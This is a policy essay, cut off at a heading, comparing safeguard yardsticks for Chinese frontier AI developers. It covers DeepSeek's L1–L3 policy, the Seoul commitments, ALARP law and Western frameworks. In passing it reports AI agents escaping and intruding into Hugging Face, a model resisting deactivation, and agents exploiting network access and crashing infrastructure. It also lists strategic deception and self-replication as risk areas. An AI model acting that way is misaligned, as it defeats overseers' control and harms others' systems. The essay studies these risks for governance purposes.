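# Which safeguard benchmark should apply to Chinese frontier AI developers

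## The question and the three candidate yardsticks

A company about to release a powerful AI model can try to prevent serious misuse by testing the model for dangerous abilities, training it to refuse certain requests, removing hazardous material from the training data, monitoring customers, or withholding the model. A safeguard benchmark, or yardstick, is the standard for judging whether those measures are adequate. People disagree about which standard should apply to the Chinese companies that now build such models. Some would hold them to what the leading Western developers do, some to what Chinese regulators require, and some to an international standard.

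In practice, the disagreement is about what a Chinese developer with a highly capable model ready must have done for its safeguards to count as adequate. Two companies may face that question within months. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), GLM-5.5, the next flagship of the Beijing developer Zhipu (which trades abroad as Z.ai), missed its expected November date and could slip into early 2027 or later because new American rules restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, may also have to delay its next flagship.

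The other main developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), MiniMax, and the consumer-internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. In 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed nine leading Chinese developers, these seven plus Baidu and StepFun, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run on their own machines and modify. Moonshot released the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 this way in July 2026, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). But Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

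Whether a developer releases its model's weights affects the choice of yardstick because some safeguards run on the developer's servers. A company that offers a model only through its own website can filter an answer or close a suspicious account. Once the weights are public, anyone who has them can run the model without the filter. They can also retrain it. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which extra training on fewer than 100 examples undid techniques meant to make models resist harmful modification.

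### Frameworks, tests and thresholds

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm from an AI model, chiefly through biological, chemical or cyber attack, or through loss of human control over the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) also covers scams, manipulation and effects on jobs. A developer could handle all of those well without checking whether its model helps a novice make a pathogen.

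Developers that test for dangerous capabilities usually publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that names the capabilities they test for, the results that trigger action, and the action that follows. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can materially help with a catastrophic act or escape human control. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required.

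In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested new models before release and could not rule out that someone might use them to help create biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that all three adopted stronger protections as a precaution, including tighter security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring. The companies acted because they could not show that the models were safe, without waiting for proof that they were dangerous.

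DeepSeek published a policy of this kind on 3 December 2026. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes four areas of concern (cyberattack, chemical and biological risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control) and three levels:

- At L1 the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model already available, and DeepSeek may release the weights once the model passes the applicable safety evaluations.
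- At L2 it matches or beats that model but falls short of the global frontier. DeepSeek must then analyse the model against its red lines and apply strict mitigations, and an internal ethics committee must approve any release of weights.
- At L3 it has reached the frontier, and the weights stay private unless DeepSeek can show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and those red lines.

DeepSeek also commits to testing each model before releasing it openly, and to doing so without the filters that protect its own website, which is how outside users would run the model.

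These thresholds are relative. The same model could be rated L2 in January and L1 in June if a rival had published a stronger one in between, even though its usefulness to an attacker would not have changed. The reasoning is that a release adds little danger if something equally dangerous is already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, published in 2026, calls this marginal risk, the difference in risk against a chosen baseline, and criticizes developers for choosing different baselines.

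### Why anyone needs a benchmark

In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The new model still outscored its predecessor, and no outside party had verified the figures.

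The percentages can't show whether that is enough, because someone has to decide how much risk may remain. Developers have mostly avoided saying. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the company promised to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level but left itself to decide what those words mean.

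British safety law has a method for handling this. It doesn't bind a company in Beijing, so we borrow only its reasoning. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to make the roof and sides of a mine road secure. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a safety measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

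The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives two extreme cases in its staff guide *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable"). It would be grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees, but obviously not to spend the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours a measure when it costs less than the value of the harm it can be expected to prevent. The British test requires the measure unless it costs more than that value multiplied by what HSE calls the "proportion factor", which is larger than one. If the factor were 3, a firm would have to spend £2 million to prevent £1 million of expected harm. HSE believes the factor should rise with the size of the risk, but has no formula for it. HSE also won't consider whether a particular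 firm can afford the measure, so on this reasoning a laboratory couldn't argue that it was too small to pay for it.

The safety magazine SHP reported that Lord Mance criticised the test in a 2011 Supreme Court judgment. HSE's guide still uses it.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies ALARP to frontier AI, where the principle is supposed to solve a problem in calculating risk. If a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity looks infinite, and so does the risk. ALARP seems to solve this only partly, at best. If B is infinite, no finite cost is ever grossly disproportionate, and the developer would have to take every conceivable measure, including never releasing anything. Someone still has to put a bound on the harm, and there is little evidence on which to base one.

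In most British cases, inspectors compare what a firm does with relevant good practice, and nobody does the calculation. Relevant good practice means the measures that the regulator recognises as the normal minimum for controlling a given hazard. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) lists possible sources, including official codes, guidance from other government departments, documents from standards bodies such as ISO, and guidance agreed by a trade federation. An unwritten practice can also count if the industry has clearly established it. A firm may do something else if it can show that its measures control the risk at least as well.

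Two qualifications arguably apply to frontier AI. First, where a single event could harm large numbers of people, good practice may not be enough, and the firm must also take any further measures that would reduce the risk and are reasonably practicable. Second, a new technology may have little or no relevant good practice yet. The firm then follows whatever good practice does apply and decides what else to do by weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it.

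### Whose practice counts

HSE lists it as a fallacy to treat the strictest company's safeguards as good practice for everyone. A few employers may adopt a high standard for their own reasons, such as reputation or an agreement with staff, and inspectors should not enforce it on others until HSE has evaluated and recognised it. So Anthropic's use of a safeguard doesn't by itself show that Moonshot must adopt it; someone has to argue that the safeguard is worth its cost.

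The typical firm's practice is no more reliable as a benchmark. HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may fall short of the legal test. If no company in a market tested for biological misuse, the omission would be normal there but might still be indefensible.

That leaves the regulator to recognise good practice. In Britain, HSE does this after discussion with employers, unions and trade bodies, and its decision settles most cases. China has something comparable. Its safety standard for generative AI lists DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu among the drafters, alongside state bodies and universities, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But good practice also has to be *relevant*, and HSE tells its staff to check that it covers all the risks of the undertaking. A standard on prohibited content, however strictly the authorities enforce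 it, would not be good practice for controlling a model that can hack into a power station.

British judges have disagreed about how far an official standard protects a firm. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (UK Supreme Court, 2011), a knitting-factory worker had lost some of her hearing after years of noise between 85 and 90 decibels. A 1972 government code recommended a limit of 90. By three votes to two, the court held that an average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s and was liable only from 1990. Two larger employers had understood the danger below 90 decibels by the start of 1983, so they were potentially liable from 1985. The dissenting judges would have held employers liable from the 1970s despite the code.

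The analogy with AI is loose but useful. A developer that has never looked into biological misuse might defend itself by citing its home regulator's rules. DeepSeek has now described four kinds of systemic risk and how it plans to test for them, so it looks more like the employers who knew of the risks.

The three yardsticks differ in whose practice counts. The Western-developer yardstick is what companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do about catastrophic risk, from evaluating models for dangerous capabilities to applying safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. The Chinese regulatory yardstick combines binding content-control rules with standards and guidance. Under the rules, public AI services must prevent prohibited or harmful output and complete an assessment and a filing before launch. The standards and guidance include the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*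 (2026) from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. The international yardstick would be a standard that no single company or government owns. It would probably draw on the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and the Seoul commitments, which are voluntary promises from a May 2024 AI summit, among other sources. Singer (2025) observed in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that a later set of commitments by Chinese companies closely resembles the Seoul commitments.

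### Grading, regulating and buying

Much of the argument over yardsticks runs together three different jobs. One is grading. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators. In the resulting report, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud received a D- and DeepSeek an F, a grade it shared with America's xAI and France's Mistral. (The evidence stopped in June, six months before DeepSeek published its policy.)

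The top grade was Anthropic's C+. A grader can set a standard higher than any company now meets, so a Chinese developer could match Anthropic in every respect and still get a mediocre grade. The reviewers also wrote that Zhipu's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment", which means the grade partly measures Chinese regulation.

Regulating is different because a company has to know the bar in advance and be able to clear it, since missing it brings a penalty. It also matters who has authority over the company. Washington can restrict the chips Zhipu trains on and Brussels can set conditions for selling in Europe, but only Beijing can order the company not to publish its weights. Beijing's reasons for doing so may differ from a safety researcher's. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure.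 The same draft could limit overseas deployment of large language models deemed "world-leading". One analyst whom Ding and Anderson quote thinks Beijing increasingly sees such capabilities as strategic assets.

An organisation deciding whether to buy or host a model asks about its own exposure. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* reports that Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked or banned DeepSeek's app on government devices. None of them had to assess biological weapons risk to make that decision. A buyer may even want fewer restrictions. When escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face in July 2026, the company analysed the intrusion with Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the forensic work, according to The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human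 control*. Whoever hosts an open-weight model can also add filters that the developer left out, so if a bank runs GLM on its own servers, the safeguards depend partly on the bank.

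## What Chinese developers have promised and what they have published

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a set of six voluntary promises. The AI Industry Alliance organised them, according to *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that specialises in AI safety. The alliance has close ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute of the industry ministry.

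Most of the leading developers signed: DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba, MiniMax, Tencent, Baidu, and ByteDance through its cloud arm, Volcano Engine. The other ten signatories were Huawei, Ant Group, 01.AI, SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile, and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. Moonshot and StepFun were not on the list. The alliance called the 17 the "first" companies to sign, so others may have joined later.

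### The six promises

In the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), the companies promise to do the following:

1. Set up safety teams and manage risk. Each company names a leader responsible for safety, forms specialist teams to assess risk, and manages risk from development through deployment. It also defines "realistic safety risk baselines" and takes appropriate safety measures for open-source work.
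2. Test models. Red teams, whose job is to attack a system and find its weaknesses, test each model before a release or update. For large models the priority is general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law.
3. Protect data. The company watches for data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from), encrypts operational data, controls who can reach it, and prevents unauthorised outputs.
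4. Secure the infrastructure. The company monitors the hardware and software that its AI runs on, attacks its own systems regularly to find holes, and prepares a response to incidents.
5. Be open about models. The company discloses its safety measures and explains what a model can do, where it applies and where it falls short. It tells the public about potential risks through model documentation, service agreements or other means.
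6. Research frontier safety. The company studies bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in newer applications such as AI agents and robots, and shares what it finds.

Very little of the text concerns catastrophic risk. It does not mention biological or chemical weapons. It mentions cyberattacks as a risk to the company, but includes no promise to check whether customers could use the model to attack others. The sixth promise mentions loss of control in two words, as a research topic.

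The "realistic safety risk baselines" in the first promise come closest to a capability threshold. But each company defines its own, and the text doesn't specify what happens when a model crosses one.

### How the Seoul commitments differ

Seven months earlier, on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies had agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The two sets of promises overlap a good deal:

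| | 2024 Chinese commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A named leader and specialist teams | Assigned roles with sufficient resources |
| Testing | Red-teaming before each release or update | Internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" |
| Openness | Capabilities, limits, risks and safety measures | Capabilities and limits, plus a published safety framework |
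| Thresholds | "Realistic safety risk baselines" | Levels at which severe risk becomes intolerable, with reasons and examples |
| If risk stays too high | Nothing specific | Do not develop or deploy the model |
| Open-source models | Appropriate safety measures | Nothing specific |
| Security | Training data, user data and infrastructure | Chiefly unreleased model weights |

Singer wrote that both sets of commitments include red-teaming to identify severe threats. This seems to overstate the Chinese commitments, whose testing priorities are reasoning ability and performance in ordinary professions.

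The main difference is that Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can bring its risk below a set threshold, while the Chinese signatories made no such promise. Each Seoul signatory first sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explains how it chose them. It then tests how close each model is to them, applies safeguards, and goes ahead only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold.

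The Seoul text doesn't name biological, chemical or cyber attack either. It refers only to "severe risks", though each company must give specific examples of situations it would find intolerable. Each company also sets its own thresholds, so a lax threshold could make its promise to stop nearly worthless.

Another gap is that the commitments apply only to "frontier AI", defined as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A Chinese developer whose best model trails the American leaders by six months could argue that it has never built a frontier model and has no obligations yet. I doubt many people would accept this from a company that signed voluntarily. Cohere and South Korea's Naver both signed and published frameworks, though neither leads the field.

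Singer suggests that the Chinese text left out the thresholds because the government wanted to show it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and red lines could have looked too restrictive. He also points out that the Chinese promises are more comprehensive on data and infrastructure security and cover open-source releases, where Chinese companies are especially competitive.

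State backing may matter more than the wording. Singer notes that in 2019 and 2020 the same alliance produced recommendations and a self-discipline pledge that later formed the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A weak voluntary promise made in 2024 could similarly become a binding rule within a few years. This isn't guaranteed, and a rule based on this text would also lack thresholds.

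### Who signed, and who followed through

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original Seoul signatories. According to Singer, the organisers had approached other Chinese companies about joining before the summit.

MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, along with Nvidia and the American start-up Magic AI, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported. All signatories were supposed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris three days later. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were in neither group of signatories, so they cannot have broken the Seoul promises.

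The three Chinese companies that signed missed the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list from an American organisation that evaluates AI models, includes all three among seven signatories that had not yet published a framework. The other four were Nvidia, France's Mistral, America's Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) also finds that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, and describes compliance as patchy worldwide.

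Developers can also weaken their commitments after publishing a framework. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached red lines.

CAICT followed up on the Chinese commitments by asking the signatories to send in details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used for safety evaluations. Companies could answer in full without making any of this public. According to Concordia AI, CAICT referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks and encouraged them to share their own methods for evaluating risk. CAICT wanted to compile best practices for the industry.

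In July 2025 the commitments were reissued at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, this time under the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association launched that February as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and at the time it had no staff or budget of its own. AI Frontiers describes the new text as slightly expanded, with marginally more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks.

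DeepSeek didn't sign the second version. That looked like a bad sign in 2025, but DeepSeek later published a risk policy anyway.

### Has Zhipu published a safety framework?

The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, found no published framework from Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and advised all three to publish one. Zhipu had promised in Seoul to do so, and has been on the list of signatories ever since.

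Zhipu returned the institute's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The survey had 34 questions on whistleblowing, outside testing before release, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams. The reviewers rated Zhipu as more transparent than its Chinese peers. They credited it with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and with measures against threats from models it uses internally. But they found no clear governance structure and no whistleblowing channel, and criticised reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity" about the most extreme risks.

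Zhipu had some safety practices and had told outsiders about them, but it had not published a document that set thresholds and committed the company to act on them. Consistent with this, Zhipu announced in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for up to two weeks on safety grounds, which Inc. Russia reported as a first for a Chinese developer. That decision covered only GLM-5.3, whereas a framework would set out how Zhipu will handle later models.

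### The framework from Shanghai

The most complete framework written in China came from outside the leading companies. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI.

It sets red lines, which mark levels of risk that nobody should tolerate, and yellow lines below them, which serve as early warnings. These lines create three zones. A model in the green zone can go into ordinary use with continued monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model reaches the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. This is very close to what the Seoul signatories promised to write.

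The laboratory and Concordia AI applied the framework to Chinese and foreign models in a companion report, which covers seven areas:

- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that runs without human control
- strategic deception
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The laboratory used Inspect, evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute, for some of the testing. AI Frontiers cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying that the findings showed Chinese risk evaluations moving closer to American and British ones.

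The framework shows that Chinese experts can write a policy of this kind and that a state-backed institution will publicly endorse one. That weakens the objection that thresholds for catastrophic risk are a foreign idea with no support in China. But the laboratory can't make commitments for DeepSeek or Alibaba, and Zhipu would break no promise of its own by releasing a model in the red zone.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

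Among those three companies, DeepSeek's policy, with its L1 to L3 levels, was the first widely noticed change to the institute's finding. DeepSeek had signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the 2025 reissue, yet its policy is closer to a Seoul framework than anything Zhipu had produced by June.

The published summary is 12 pages long, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article from the technology outlet Zhidongxi. DeepSeek promises a model card (a short public description of a model) with every general-purpose model it releases, and a technical report where appropriate.

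DeepSeek plans to test what a model is capable of, what it tends to do, and whether the safeguards work, according to 魏 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线*, an article for the Chinese news site iFeng. Testing a model's tendencies separately makes sense because the ability to deceive people poses a different problem from an inclination to do so. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

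An ethics committee supervises all this. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, who come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The people who approve a risky release therefore all work for the company that wants to make it, and some work on the product. 刘 adds that the committee can invite outside experts when necessary.

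DeepSeek has thresholds and a procedure for models that cross them, and it has said it won't release a model if the risk is unacceptable. The Seoul signatories' promise is broader on one point, since it covers developing a model as well as deploying it, while press accounts of DeepSeek's policy describe conditions for release. This difference matters because a dangerous model can escape human control or be stolen even if the company never releases it.

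Outsiders may also struggle to check whether DeepSeek keeps its word. Releasing the weights of an L3 model depends on a safety margin that the company records internally. Unless DeepSeek publishes that record, the public will see only that the company released the weights.

DeepSeek has allowed some outside scrutiny, though. It commissioned an evaluation of the August version of its V4 Pro model from Concordia AI, which published the results in late November. The evaluation covered cyberattack, biological and chemical threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. According to Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026), DeepSeek promised not to review, change or veto the conclusions. That is a strong condition for a paying client to accept, and some of the published findings were unflattering.

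The outside test results came out about three months after the model did, too late to affect the decision to release it. A developer that wanted outside testing to work as a safeguard would get the results before release. Hoje Macau reports that Tencent and Zhipu have also recently used outside evaluators.

### Company steps in autumn 2026

Several other companies acted that autumn, mostly without publishing a general policy.

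In October, ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, announced a separate department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness, according to *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* in the Singapore newspaper 联合早报. The department's job includes preventing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from advanced models. It will write rules for model behaviour, build evaluations and protective systems, and monitor risks. Its head reports directly to the head of Seed. Chinese media described it as the first such department at a Chinese frontier laboratory. Until then, most Chinese developers had handled safety within their general compliance systems.

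The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* adds that the unit planned to recruit ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. Seed said it would give them computing resources comparable to those of the teams that build its frontier models. That would be a serious investment if ByteDance follows through, because computing power is scarce in China and the safety team would compete for it with teams preparing models for release. So far, ByteDance has announced a plan, begun hiring and described what the department will work on, but we don't yet know which results would stop a launch.

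Moonshot removed cyber-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and from the practice environments used in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. It wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in The Indian Express. This amounts to a one-line threshold that, like DeepSeek's levels, depends on what other developers have already released.

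There are reasons not to make too much of the cyber limits. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, noted in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that the model still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark. Cyber limits also don't address biological risks. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* reports that Moonshot had to conduct a review after researchers got its Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons.

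Moonshot's motive is also unclear. It announced the curbs about a week after the commerce ministry proposed its export ban. Tencent cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Ding and Anderson link these moves to the government's proposal. Weakening a model's hacking skills has the same effect whether or not the company did it because it expected a ban, so the motive matters mainly for guessing what the company will do about dangers that Beijing hasn't mentioned.

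Moonshot was not among the 17 signatories of 2024, but it has arguably done more about one catastrophic risk than some companies that were. Whether a company has signed a commitment seems to be a poor guide to what it does.

### What non-publication can and can't show

The best count of the safety results Chinese companies publish comes from SemiAnalysis's review of 857 models that nine developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reports that 31 of them (3.6%) had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine (1.1%) had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 of the releases. They counted tests for toxicity and privacy as well as for dangerous capabilities, so the share with published tests for catastrophic risk cannot be higher.

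SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Concordia AI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro has since filled part of that gap, but only after the model's release.

The 3.6% figure covers nearly six years of releases, and many of those were presumably small or specialised models that nobody would expect to come with a biological weapons test. The Indian Express also notes that the report has no comparable figure for American developers. A count of flagship models alone would be more informative.

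SemiAnalysis counted publications, but a company can test a model without publishing the results, and there is good reason to think some Chinese companies do. According to Mint, DeepSeek has said publicly, in general terms, that it runs safety assessments and red-team tests throughout development. SemiAnalysis was right not to count such claims, because outsiders can't check them.

Other testing happens through the state. In July 2025 CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT has found high risks in Chinese models but publishes most of the results without naming the model. An official in Beijing may therefore know a good deal about a particular model that isn't in its public documentation.

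Some companies also face pressure to stay quiet. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes a public ledger of software vulnerabilities that Zhipu built from GLM-5.3's findings. Zhipu said the ledger listed only flaws that were already public. It later took the ledger down and said future findings would go through state vulnerability databases. Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

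Even so, Colville found that some Chinese developers' technical papers describe agents that exploited network access and, in some cases, crashed the company's own infrastructure. None of the papers disclosed an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment or causing an incident in somebody else's systems. That could mean that neither has happened, or that nobody has written it up.

However, there is evidence that the silence sometimes reflects a lack of work. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around the World AI Conference, concludes that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. If so, they probably test thoroughly for what the regulator asks about and much less for anything else. ByteDance's new department is further evidence of this, since a company already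 running a large biological-risk programme would have had less need to announce a new department.

How much a company's failure to publish test results should count against it depends on who is judging. A grader can reasonably give no credit for unpublished work, because otherwise any company could get a good mark by claiming it had done the tests. A regulator can demand the results in private, so it doesn't have to guess. A foreign buyer can't demand them, but it can ask Zhipu or Alibaba for its biological and cyber evaluations before signing a contract, and run its own if the company refuses.

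## The case for the leading Western developers' safeguards

A foreign buyer who asks Zhipu or Alibaba for biological and cyber evaluations is already holding them to part of what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. The argument for holding Chinese developers to the rest has four steps:

1. Catastrophic harm crosses borders, so people everywhere have a stake in what a Chinese company releases.
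2. Models with equal dangerous capabilities create an equal hazard, whoever built them.
3. Some developers have shown that certain safeguards are feasible by running them on commercial products.
4. So any developer with a comparable model owes the same safeguards.

The claim that the harm would cross borders is the hardest to dispute. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, and an epidemic on that scale would not stay in the attacker's country.

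Equally capable models can differ in hazard, because hazard also depends on how many people can use them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a small private deployment as potentially much less risky than a public one. By that reasoning, a Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights creates a greater hazard than an American company selling the same capability through accounts it can monitor. A delay, however, can reduce the hazard. Google DeepMind thinks defenders could adapt to AI-assisted cyberattacks, partly by automating their own defences, so if a Chinese model reaches a given level of hacking skill six months after an American one, its targets may be better protected. The company is less hopeful about some chemical and biological threats, where defences are difficult to build.

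The evidence for feasibility is strongest for ASL-3, Anthropic's package of protections against chemical and biological misuse, which the company already runs while selling its models. The evidence is weaker for more demanding safeguards. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, that security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves now appears only among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, claims that the level above that isn't currently possible. The feasibility argument therefore supports asking Zhipu to match Anthropic's current practice much more strongly than it supports asking Zhipu to meet Anthropic's recommendations.

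To show that Chinese developers should adopt a feasible safeguard, supporters of the Western benchmark must also show that it is worth its cost. HSE would not let inspectors impose one firm's high standard on everyone without first judging it worth the sacrifice. Supporters can argue that a safeguard prevents the same harm in either country, so a filter that is worth its cost to Anthropic should also be worth it to Zhipu, unless Zhipu would have to pay far more for it.

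### What the frameworks contain

The thresholds in these frameworks mostly describe what a model could do for a particular kind of person. A model crosses Anthropic's lower biological threshold if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use it to develop a new weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Another threshold covers AI that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost.

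Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research. It sets an alert threshold below each level to give warning before a model reaches it. It also tries to test models with the extra software and computing power that an attacker might add.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, said the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. Three and a half weeks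 later, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. Given the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Once a model crosses a threshold, the most developed safeguard against misuse is the classifier, a separate AI model that reads requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic (2026) has published its 2024 plans for a four-layer system. First, access controls vary the protections depending on the customer. Second, classifiers score each answer as the model writes it, so the system can cut it off partway. Third, a slower check passes suspicious conversations from a cheap model to a stronger one. Fourth, staff look for new "jailbreaks" (tricks that get around the safeguards), with help from a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders who find them, and retrain the classifiers against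 them.

These safeguards don't work against someone who steals the model's weights. Anthropic therefore planned in 2024 to require several people to authorise access to the weights, and to make that access temporary. Google DeepMind uses security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. For models that could seriously help with a biological attack or a cyberattack, it recommends slightly more than level 2, which might include background checks, a team that watches for insider threats and round-the-clock incident response. For a model that could fully automate the work of its own AI researchers, it recommends level 4. In May 2025, however, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security had to withstand.

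Some customers have good reasons to use the most dangerous functions. Anthropic planned to vet such organisations for trustworthiness and the benefit of their work, then relax its filters for them. This became more pressing in 2026, when its Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, which defenders would want to know about as much as attackers.

External testing before release is the weakest part of the Western developers' safeguards. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with the most diverse external testing, but reports that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay their testers, and that OpenAI's external tests finished only after the company had used the model widely in-house. One reviewer found "no independent audit" at Anthropic. DeepSeek's arrangement with Concordia AI came too late to affect the release, but DeepSeek promised not to veto the findings, which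 is the kind of clear guarantee the institute often found missing.

OpenAI has since proposed a more thorough review by outside auditors. *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the auditors would check over a longer period whether evidence supports the company's safety claims, where its filters fail, and whether its capability tests are sound. They would also investigate serious incidents. In September OpenAI was still discussing pilot projects with possible auditors.

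Zhipu can't apply classifiers, weight security or restricted access to copies of GLM that others have downloaded. Above a threshold, the Western benchmark therefore comes close to a ban on open weights. Google DeepMind allows itself an exception when the benefits of open release outweigh the risks, and a fair benchmark would have to offer Chinese developers the same exception. They could also rely on safeguards that stay with the weights, such as Moonshot's removal of cyber material from the training data, if they could show that these work well enough.

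### What American states have made law

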